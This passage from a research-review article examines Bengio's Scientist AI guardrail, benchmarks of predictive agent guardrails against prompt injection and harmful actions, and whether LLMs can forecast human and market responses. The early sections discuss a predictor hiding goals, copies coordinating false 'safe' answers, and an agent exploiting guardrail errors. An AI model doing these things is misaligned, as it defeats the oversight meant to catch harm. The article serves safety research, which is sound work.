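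It is hard to know whether the predictor has goals of its own. Training changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss, rather than picking a random network with a low loss, and it may favour general methods, such as planning, over long lists of special cases. That could raise C_bad even without any signal about consequences. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding random noise to training might weaken such accidental preferences, but they leave studying the effect to future work.

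The lack of memory between questions helps only a little. Separate copies of the predictor can coordinate without communicating, because they have the same weights and can apply the same policy. The scaffold may also include earlier questions in the context it sends. A predictor could then pass information to its later answers, either directly or through changes in the world that show up in the next question.

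The premise about rarity is also why the guarantee requires training from scratch. R_shell describes networks with random weights, which have not yet learned anything. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the resulting protection covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only with incredible luck. An existing language model has already learned how people deceive one another and pursue long-term goals, so coordinated patterns of false answers might be much more common from the beginning if training started from one.

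### Knowledge that never reaches the answers

A network may also have information that its answers do not reflect. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio agreed with Wiblin's guess that current language models represent what is true and then distort it when they answer. The problem of getting a model to report what it has learned is called eliciting latent knowledge.

Scientist AI partly addresses this by having the predictor reason through sentences that the Explainer proposes. A model's written reasoning can sound convincing even if it did not produce the model's answer. In this design, an explanation that did not support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises.

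The method can reveal only what the network can express in words. Suppose the bank's predictor has learned a payment pattern that often comes before a run, but no reasonably short sentence describes it. The Explainer cannot propose the pattern as a statement, so people who read the explanation will not learn about it. A hidden goal might be just as hard to express. Fast answers come without any explanation, so auditors have even less to inspect when a scaffold relies on them for speed.

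Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety result does not need a full solution to this problem. Knowledge that never affects an answer does no harm. A hidden goal has to show up either in the explanations, where auditors could find it, or in a coordinated pattern of false "safe" answers. The theorem is supposed to make the second case very unlikely, so the argument depends on whether the premises about rarity and training hold.

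### How to test the argument

The 2026 paper proposes a test that could disprove the premise about rarity. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and group them into narrow bands by loss. They would then search each band for predictors that approve coordinated harmful plans, concentrating on the bands where training usually ends. If they found many dangerous predictors in one band, the claim that R_shell is small would be false.

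Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less. If 300 trained predictors from a band all turned out to be safe, the researchers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such predictors are dangerous. No feasible number of training runs could confirm a probability as low as 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues accept that a case for safety needs arguments about the structure of the problem or special methods for sampling rare networks, some of which come from statistical physics.

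In a second test, researchers could compare predictors with equal loss and check whether anything that training responds to, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss, helps to identify the dangerous ones. If it does, training may be favouring them by accident. The researchers would need a substitute for real danger, such as a harmless pattern of false answers planted in some of the networks.

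The paper reports no results from either test and leaves detailed protocols for specific threats to future work. Nobody can yet run the tests on the complete design because no working prototype exists. Researchers could sensibly start with small networks trained on artificial worlds, where they can calculate the exact posterior and see which errors share a cause.

### What the theorem leaves out

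The theorem covers only harm from the predictor's own hidden tendencies. It doesn't cover harm from ordinary mistakes or from questions that an attacker designs to mislead the predictor. These exclusions matter for a guardrail because an agent could search for unrelated errors in the predictor and combine them into a harmful plan. The agent would then supply the coordination that the predictor is assumed to lack.

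The theorem also doesn't cover misuse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He also said he now considers a small group using AI to seize power more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he sees a way to prevent the latter. Such a group could still use a perfectly honest predictor to help it plan.

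The largest exclusion is agents that people build from the predictor. LawZero itself intends to build such agents after the guardrail. In the same interview, Bengio said that companies want agents and that an honest predictor can be used to make one. A scaffold would query the predictor for how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose what to do. LawZero therefore accepts that tools can become agents, and hopes to control how this happens.

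Bengio's main concern about this plan is that the part that chooses actions could learn to exploit errors in the part that predicts harm. He considers the problem hopeless if the two are true adversaries, because no guardrail will be perfect. LawZero would instead train one network to do both jobs and to avoid actions for which it rates its own harm forecasts as unreliable. This safeguard depends on the network recognising its own errors, so it would fail if a misunderstanding also made the network overconfident.

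Bengio said in April that the same kind of mathematics would provide guarantees for the agent. The July paper contains no such proof, and Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for agents built on the predictor as future work. The existing argument is hard to extend to an agent because it relies on training that never selects anything for its consequences, while an agent has to select actions for their consequences. Bengio suggests that the network could learn from records of any agent's actions and their outcomes, without being rewarded for its own results. Those records would eventually include the new agent's actions, and a proof would have to show that this does not create the feedback that the predictor's training rules out.

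## Predictive guardrails built from language models

Several groups have already built working predictive guardrails that are much simpler than a Scientist AI. Most give an ordinary language model the current situation and the agent's proposed action, and ask it to describe what will happen next and what could go wrong later. A gate, serving as the scaffold, then allows or blocks the action based on the answer.

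These guardrails use the same loop as LawZero's design but a different kind of forecast. A Scientist AI would weigh many theories and return the probability of a stated harmful event, whereas a language model usually writes one account of the future, followed by a score or a label such as "unsafe". A score of 0.8 does not mean that harm follows 80% of the time. In the example of the bank's maintenance email, a model that wrote only the most likely account would leave out the rumour theory, which accounts for most of the risk.

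### SafePred step by step

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They had seen such an agent try to fix a Python project by changing the system-wide Python version. A reactive guardrail would probably allow this because the change fixes the immediate problem. But the change can break system services that depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

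SafePred, which came out in February 2026, works as follows:

1. Before the task starts, a language model turns written safety rules into a structured list of policies. The list also includes a general policy that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action. The predictor receives it along with a text description of the screen, the task, the policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
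3. The predictor describes the immediate change on the screen, such as a dialog box opening.
4. It describes the longer-term effect, including whether the action helps or obstructs the task and whether anyone could undo it.
5. It lists the policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
6. If the score is low enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the predictor writes advice, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a set number of attempts.

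In the fourth step, the predictor makes a general judgement of where the action leads, rather than simulating each later step. Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable because errors accumulate and an attacker can interfere at any point. In one test, a script requested administrator rights and the agent was about to enter the word "password". The predictor flagged the risk that the password could end up in logs or shared code, and the agent stopped and waited for a person to type it.

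The main tests used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. They included 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, some with prompt injections and others in which the agent's own mistakes can do damage. WASP has 84 web tasks with prompt injections. HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, also used Qwen3-Max.

| Guardrail | Policies followed, OS-Harm | Tasks completed, OS-Harm | Policies followed, WASP | Tasks completed, WASP |
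|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred helps agents finish more tasks, which is unusual for a guardrail. Part of the reason is probably its general policy, which makes it flag useless actions as well as harmful ones. In one case, it gave an action a high risk score only because the agent kept repeating it without making progress. Because the score mixes harm with lack of progress, a bank could not use it to determine the risk of a run.

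The evidence that SafePred foresees long-term harm is much weaker. Chen and colleagues count all the WASP attacks as short-term risks and 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term ones. The agent followed the policies in 41 of those 44 tasks without a guardrail, 41 with HarmonyGuard and all 44 with SafePred. Removing the long-term forecast from SafePred brought the figure back to about 41. This fits the claim that foresight helps, but the difference is only three tasks. The paper also gives a 35% completion rate for the long-term tasks with SafePred, the same as the overall rate, but the overall and short-term results together imply 25%, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent.

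SafePred raised average token use from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled the time taken, as did HarmonyGuard. A version with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1,417 forecasts by larger models, followed the policies in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks and completed 23% of them. Its training examples came from the same benchmark, so it might do worse elsewhere.

### Faster and more specialised designs

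Writing out a forecast for every action is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that forecasts in numbers instead of text. A language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, and a small network keeps a fixed-size summary of the session. The network predicts what the summary will be after the proposed action. It uses this prediction to compute one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and then create a public link to it. Only the last step exposes the file, but the second score should rise before then.

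DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, over 400 times faster than SafePred in the same tests. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build slowly, it intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe sessions, on average 3.6 steps ahead. The tradeoff for this speed is that people cannot read its forecasts to see why it intervened.

Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by finding the highest score in each of a set of safe sessions and choosing a level that only a small share of those scores exceed. This limits false alarms in similar sessions, but not necessarily in different ones. DreamGuard wrongly flagged 3.7% of safe sessions on SafetyDrift, which it was trained on, and 29.4% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools.

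In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained one model to summarise how an unfinished session will continue and then use that summary to judge whether the session is safe. They trained it on 75,180 partial sessions simulated by language models and labelled by GPT-5.5. With this guardrail, an average of 7.1% of test cases across four benchmarks ended in a successful attack or another unsafe outcome, compared with an average of 23.0% for six other guardrails and 39.7% without one.

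The training rewards a summary equally for matching what happened next and for leading the model to the right safety label. A Scientist AI would get no reward for leading to the right label. Because the labels come from recorded sessions, this reward does not encourage the model to change the world, but it can reward a false forecast that happens to produce the right label. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded only usefulness, the agent completed 39% of harmless tasks instead of 68%, and more attacks succeeded. Rewarding only accuracy gave similarly poor results.

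*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, before the agent chooses an action. The guardrail runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools. It predicts the state each tool call would lead to and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. It also hides any tools that would be dangerous to have in the new state. For example, an agent with administrator rights might switch off a firewall to make a connection work. If the guardrail hides the tool for switching off the firewall, the agent can still open the one port it needs. On ToolEmu, which simulates tasks where agents can cause accidents, the guardrail raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, while its utility score fell from 0.25 to 0.22.

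*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate phones, where a single tap can make a purchase. Its model first checks the user's instruction. Then, for each action the agent proposes, it describes in words the screen that would follow and labels the action safe or unsafe. For an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a combined score for safety and usefulness rose from 0.191 to 0.596. This score does not show how much of the gain came from the forecasts rather than the initial check. Some labels in the training data also seem too strict. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the label for clicking the checkout button is "unsafe".

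*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), formerly Pro2Guard, comes closest to computing the probability of a defined harm event. Experts choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recorded sessions to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. It then computes the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state using probabilistic model checking, an established method for analysing such chains.

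The bank could use the same method if it had the data. Suppose the email starts a rumour with probability 0.02. On each day that the rumour circulates, there is a 30% chance of a bank run, a 20% chance that the rumour dies out and a 50% chance that it continues. If x is the probability that a rumour ends in a run, then

x = 0.3 + 0.5x,

so x is 0.6. The risk from rumours is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, the same as the rumour theory's share of the bank's 0.0145. The answer is only as good as the daily probabilities, though, and a bank has seen too few rumours to count them reliably.

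In household tasks, where data are plentiful, ProbGuard cut unsafe behaviour by 65% when it prompted the agent to reconsider, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it normally would. Stopping the agent outright cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. In driving tests, the system gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

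### Comparisons with reactive checks

Comparisons of whole systems give conflicting results. SafePred did better than HarmonyGuard in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but the gap nearly disappeared when each guardrail only had to label recorded actions as safe or unsafe. On that task, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. The reactive gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was right 89.4% of the time and had fewer false alarms than either.

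Lin and colleagues tested SafePred on four other benchmarks, and it scored below GuardAgent, a reactive guardrail, on all of them. The score combines the share of unsafe sessions caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On SafetyDrift, where foresight should matter most, SafePred flagged 37% of the unsafe sessions and 44% of the safe ones, which is worse than chance. But GuardAgent had done worst of the four systems in the labelling test by Chen and colleagues. Each group tested its own system against competitors it had set up itself, which may explain some of the disagreement.

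Removing the forecast from a single system is a better test, because little else changes. Xiong and colleagues did this on three benchmarks:

| Version of the JANUS guardrail | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| With its own forecast | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Without a forecast when in use | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Never trained to forecast | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Given the true continuation | 5.2% | 68.0% |

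The forecast improved both safety and task completion, so it did more than make the guardrail stricter. It also gave most of the benefit of knowing the real continuation. When Lin and colleagues removed next-state prediction from DreamGuard, it still caught almost as many unsafe sessions on a benchmark of security failures, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. These two experiments are the best evidence so far that forecasting improves on a reactive check.

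A reactive check that judges single actions well may still do little to make whole tasks safer. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested guardrails that classified actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best was right 79.9% of the time. They then gave an agent 45 ordinary tasks in which an easy shortcut would do damage. In one, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that the agent should keep. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail, it still completed 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell only to 15. No one has tried a predictive guardrail on this benchmark, so it is unclear whether one would have prevented more unsafe completions.

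### Optional and binding forecasts

The most thorough test of predictive guardrails is *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), in which four models acted as agents in digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The agents worked with no forecast, an optional forecast that they could request and then ignore, or a binding forecast that blocked an action when the predicted risk was too high. After a block, the agent could propose a revised action. The forecasts followed SafePred's method, and the same model usually served as both agent and predictor.

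In the digital workflows, the safety score measures how well an agent stays within its limits on tools, files and information sharing. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional | Safety, binding | Completion, no forecast | Completion, optional | Completion, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
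| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Binding forecasts improved safety for all four agents, although GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. The results were worse on household tasks, where binding forecasts raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety only for Gemini, from 20.4% to 33.0%. GLM's share fell from 28.3% to 21.2%, and Qwen's and GPT's fell slightly.

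Some of these differences are probably noise. In the household tasks, GPT's share of confirmed safe completions was 27.5% with no forecast available and 22.0% when forecasts were optional, but it never requested one, so forecasts cannot have caused the difference. In the digital workflows, three separate tests of Qwen without forecasts gave safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points in those workflows could therefore be chance, but the gains of 8.3 points for Qwen and 10.1 for GLM are much larger than the 2-point spread across the three tests.

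Optional forecasts did little to make the agents safer. The agents requested one in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to go ahead. In one case, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report. The forecast predicted no violation, so the agent filed the report, but the evaluator recorded a breach of the access rules. These results support LawZero's choice to put the decision in a separate program instead of advising the agent.

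Binding forecasts increased average token use per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 in the digital workflows, a factor of 6.31, and from 45,000 to 141,000 in the household tasks, a factor of 3.15. Much of the increase came from resending the history and policies to the predictor for each check, and from the agent's revisions.

Zhao and colleagues also tried separate predictors for Qwen. Binding forecasts from Gemini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised Qwen's safety score by 2.7 and 3.7 points respectively, less than the 8.3 points from its own forecasts. This is weak evidence for letting agents check themselves, because the main reason for a separate predictor is that an agent might mislead its overseers, and the study did not test for such deception.

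### Missed risks and longer horizons

In a separate test, seven models made forecasts from recorded sessions. Each model saw a session up to a certain point and the agent's next action, then judged whether that action, or a specified later one, would break a safety rule. The latest action they judged was the sixth in the digital workflows and the third in the household tasks.

Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first one, even when their overall accuracy stayed about the same. This can happen because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a predictor catches three of them without any false alarms. It classifies 93 of the 100 actions correctly but misses 70% of the risky ones. A predictor that called every action safe would still be right 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that some models with lower overall accuracy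 were better at detecting risks, so a company that chose its predictor by accuracy could pick one that misses more of them.

The decline varied by model. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the environments in which agents work, detected risks at a fairly steady rate across horizons when asked directly about a later action. Some other models recovered at the longest horizons.

The test was harder than a guardrail's job in one respect. The predictor had to identify which later action would be risky, and that depends on what the agent does in between. If it predicted a leak at the third action and the leak came at the fourth, this counted as two errors, although a guardrail would have been right to intervene. The bank's harm event avoids this problem because it covers a whole week.

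Other evidence suggests that early warnings are difficult. When the guardrail by Xiong and colleagues had access to only the first quarter of each session, 28.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.2% when it had access to the whole session.

### What inverted forecasts show about blocking

Zhao and colleagues then changed the content of the binding forecasts to find out whether it mattered. In one version, they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text but kept the verdict to allow or block. In another, they reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked what the predictor considered safe and allowed what it considered risky. They also replaced the forecasts with facts, by carrying out each action in a copy of the environment (a sandbox) and reporting what happened. These are Qwen's scores in the digital workflows:

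| What the gate and the agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal binding forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation, same verdict | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The inverted forecasts gave the highest safety score, but the agent finished almost nothing. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion in the same condition. The safety score is based on the number of violations an agent commits, and an agent that can hardly act commits few. A gate that blocked every action would score at least as well on safety without using a predictor.

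The bank's guardrail in the earlier false-alarm example blocked about 1,009 of 100,000 actions, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. An inverted version would allow those 1,009 actions and block the other 98,991. The bank might still suffer less harm than with no guardrail, because most agents would get stuck before reaching a harmful action.

A better safety score therefore doesn't prove that a guardrail can predict anything. A stronger test would compare the guardrail with a gate that blocks the same number of actions at random, but Zhao and colleagues did not include this comparison. Qwen's results with normal forecasts look better than random blocking, since safety rose by 8.3 points and completion fell by only 1.2. GLM's results are harder to judge, because safety rose by 10.1 points but completion fell by 8.4.

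Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents do not use forecasts faithfully, since safety stayed high when the explanations were irrelevant. But the gate still had the real verdict, which is the part of the forecast that triggers a block. The agent no longer had the reason for each block, and its completion score fell by 10.5 points. Explanations seem to help an agent find an acceptable way to finish its task, even if they are not needed to stop it.

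The sandbox results show the limits of looking one step ahead. Qwen and GLM were no safer when they knew the actual result of each action than when they relied on forecasts, but Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Violations remained in every case, partly because a correct report on one action does not cover what the agent does next.

### How far the results apply to a purpose-trained predictor

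Nearly all the predictors in the November study were general-purpose language models, trained by imitation and reward and then prompted to forecast risk. The study therefore shows what can go wrong with this approach, but it does not measure how well a Scientist AI would work.

LawZero's training is meant to prevent some of the failures. In one household task, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor returned advice to switch off the strip. The simulation did not allow this, so the agent proposed pouring the water again. The predictor now put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate allowed the action, and the task failed its safety check. Training that penalises inconsistent probabilities might have prevented this drop in the estimate. Maintaining several theories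 at once might also reduce the number of missed risks.

There is also some evidence that training a predictor for the task helps. When Wang, Ren and colleagues left out the stage that teaches SafeMCP's model how the environment responds to actions, the harmful-behaviour score on the AgentHarm benchmark rose from 0.19 to 0.26, and performance on harmless requests fell slightly. But SafeMCP, DreamGuard and JANUS all learn from examples labelled as safe or unsafe, which builds one idea of harm into each model. A Scientist AI would first learn how the world works, and people would specify the harm event afterwards. The work on these three systems doesn't test whether that approach works.

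Even a much better predictor would have to forecast the agent's later decisions, and blocking an action would still leave a task unfinished whenever the agent found no safe alternative.

Harm is also far more common in the benchmarks than it would normally be for a guardrail against disasters. If only 1 session in 10,000 were unsafe, DreamGuard would raise about 384 false alarms for every correct one at its SafetyDrift error rates, which are among the best reported.

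A direct test would keep the agents and the gate from the November study and change only the predictor, with a random gate and a reactive check for comparison. Researchers could already run this test with the models from JANUS and DreamGuard, but testing Scientist AI has to wait for a working prototype.

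## Predicting how people and societies will respond

Most tests of predictive guardrails so far measure what an action does inside a computer system. The bank's email does no damage there. If it causes harm, it does so through the people who read it, and forecasting their response involves four different questions:

- How will one person react? Will a particular customer with $40,000 in savings move the money after reading the email?
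- How will a population react on average? How many more customers will withdraw money than if the bank had stayed silent?
- How will an event turn out? Will withdrawals exceed 5% of deposits within a week?
- Would the people affected call the result harmful? If no run follows but thousands of customers spend a worried evening, did the bank harm them?

The bank's H is an event. Much of the research on simulating people concerns individuals and averages, and success there does not guarantee success at predicting events.

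### One person

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) presents Centaur, an unusually broad model of individual choices. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. It predicts a person's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's earlier choices.

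Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the choices made by people outside its training data, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the specific tasks. Centaur still predicted choices better than the others when a game's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a game had three options instead of two.

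Liu and Ding (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, 2025) doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. They took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with one to always answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would have stopped predicting people's choices. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even after Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of earlier choices. Centaur did better with the original text, so it made some use of the instructions, but much of its success seems to come from patterns such as people repeating or alternating their answers.

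This is a serious problem for a guardrail, because the proposed action is what's new in the situation, like the instructions in an experiment. A model that predicts a customer's response mostly from past behaviour would miss the effect of the email.

Centaur also has trouble when it continues from its own simulated choices instead of a real person's. In one task, the better option becomes the worse one partway through, and people switch after several trials. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur never adapted in some runs. Another task varies how many choices people have left, which affects how much they explore. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people in this task, but the later paper found that the number of choices left did not affect Centaur's exploration the way it affects people's. A simulation can therefore match people's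 average behaviour and still wrongly predict how they respond to a change.

Other researchers build "digital twins", which are language models that answer questions as a particular person would. In the best-known example, Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. They measured how accurately each twin predicted the person's survey answers, then divided that by how consistently the person gave the same answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means that the twin matches the person's answers as well as the person does when asked again. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the interview-based twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins that knew only demographic facts such as age. On economic games, where people make decisions about money, the interview-based twins scored only 0.66.

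Such scores can overstate how well twins capture individual differences. Nearly everyone would be more upset by losing their savings than by a slow banking app. A twin that always gives the population's average answer gets this right for nearly every customer, but it cannot predict which customers will move their money. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore tested whether twins' answers to each question varied from person to person as the real answers did. Answers from twins with no information about the person had a correlation of 0.08 with the real ones. Detailed twins did better, but their correlation was only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

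More recent studies had similar results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that many models' predictions stayed close to population averages whatever information the models were given about the person. Their average error was low because most people are near the average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* had slightly more hopeful results in predicting people's reactions on social media.

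A bank with a million small depositors mostly doesn't need forecasts of what each one will do. But if one company holds 6% of the deposits, that company's treasurer alone can cause H, and the evidence on twins gives little reason to trust a forecast of what one treasurer will do.

### The average response

Models are better at predicting how a message changes the average answer of a large group. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition of 70 survey experiments. They predicted each effect by subtracting one condition's simulated answers from another's. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects.

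The 2026 *Nature* version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and its predictions remained strongly correlated with the results for studies that were unpublished when its training ended. The correlation was lower for 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

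GPT-4 also consistently overestimated the size of effects. Correlation does not reflect this error, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. But overestimates can cause false alarms in a guardrail with a fixed threshold, by pushing the predicted level of an acceptable risk above it.

The strongest recent evidence comes from Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, in which models predicted the effects found in economic studies from the studies' registered plans. The results came out only after the models' training data ended. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 used randomised designs, so the forecasts concern what an intervention causes, which is also what the guardrail needs to predict. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

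Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, which makes different outcomes comparable. On the 862 questions GPT-6 Astra was eligible to answer, its median error was 0.053, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect of the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting that average and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

Suppose 2% of the bank's customers make a large withdrawal in an ordinary week. The standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 0.7 percentage points. A predictor with errors of this size would easily distinguish an email that drives 10% of customers to withdraw from one that has no effect, but it could easily confuse a harmless email with one that raises withdrawals from 2% to 2.7%.

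The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For each prediction, the models gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, but for GPT-5.1 it did so only 65.3% of the time. Wider ranges generally came with larger errors, so a scaffold could send actions with wide ranges to a person.

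Vivalt's sample is an easier test than a guardrail would face. It contains few interventions that made things worse, because researchers rarely run trials they expect to do harm. A few papers account for much of the total forecasting error, which matters because a guardrail most needs to catch actions with unexpectedly large effects. Studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast, which suggests that the scaffold should describe the proposed action and its setting in detail.

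### Differences between groups

An accurate average can hide a group that reacts very differently. Suppose 5% of the bank's customers once lost savings in a bank failure. After the email, 40% of them would withdraw their money, compared with 1% of everyone else, so almost 3% of all customers would withdraw. A model that treated this group like everyone else would predict 1%.

Language models tend to make errors of this kind. A 2025 paper by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, cited in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), argued that models standing in for human participants can misrepresent identity groups and understate the differences within them. *The AI interviewer* reports a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an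 effect whose size depends on something else, such as whether the reader has lived through a bank failure. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents in Social Science Research* (2025) reports that models have had blind spots in field experiments involving gender, ethnicity or social norms.

Training models on real responses improves their predictions of how people will answer. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of training, their best model matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better. But as *Statistical realism* notes in its title, a realistic distribution of answers doesn't prove that a model can predict the effect of an intervention. A model could perfectly reproduce today's spread of opinion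 about the bank and still misjudge how the email would shift it.

### Elections, markets and bank runs

An event such as a bank run depends on how people respond to one another, so small errors about individuals can make a forecast completely wrong. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with the example of a riot, and the same reasoning applies to a bank with 100 customers. One withdraws whatever happens, another withdraws once one person has, the next once two people have, and so on up to a customer who waits for 99 others. Everyone ends up withdrawing. If the customer who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, the first withdrawal sets off no others and there is no run, even though a survey would find the two sets of customers almost identical.

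Simulations are weaker at predicting interactions between people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tried to replicate nine laboratory experiments from operations management with 11 older models. Experiments with a single decision-maker were easier to replicate than those with several people reacting to each other.

A forecaster can also predict a bank run without simulating every customer, by starting from how often similar banks have had runs and adjusting for the circumstances, as human forecasters do. AI systems have become very good at this. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the probabilities that models give to future events, whose outcomes they cannot have memorised. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of figures such as economic statistics, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks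 AI progress. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, AI had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

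Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Results from the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting tournament, partly answer the objection. AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved cautioned in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

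The more important objection for a guardrail is that the benchmark's market questions partly measure the ability to recognise a good forecast that already exists, because forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in the pseudonymous forum post *The copier line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had improved on that price. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none scored reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. This applied to the superforecasters' median forecast as well as to the AI systems. Nobody trades on whether one bank's email will cause a run, so the bank's predictor would have no market price to start from.

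The bank's question is also conditional on the email going out. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought AI had improved since then but still trailed top superforecasters on such questions. A new benchmark was in preparation. Vivalt's results are more encouraging, but they concern average effects in trials, not the chance that a whole population panics.

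### When people change their behaviour

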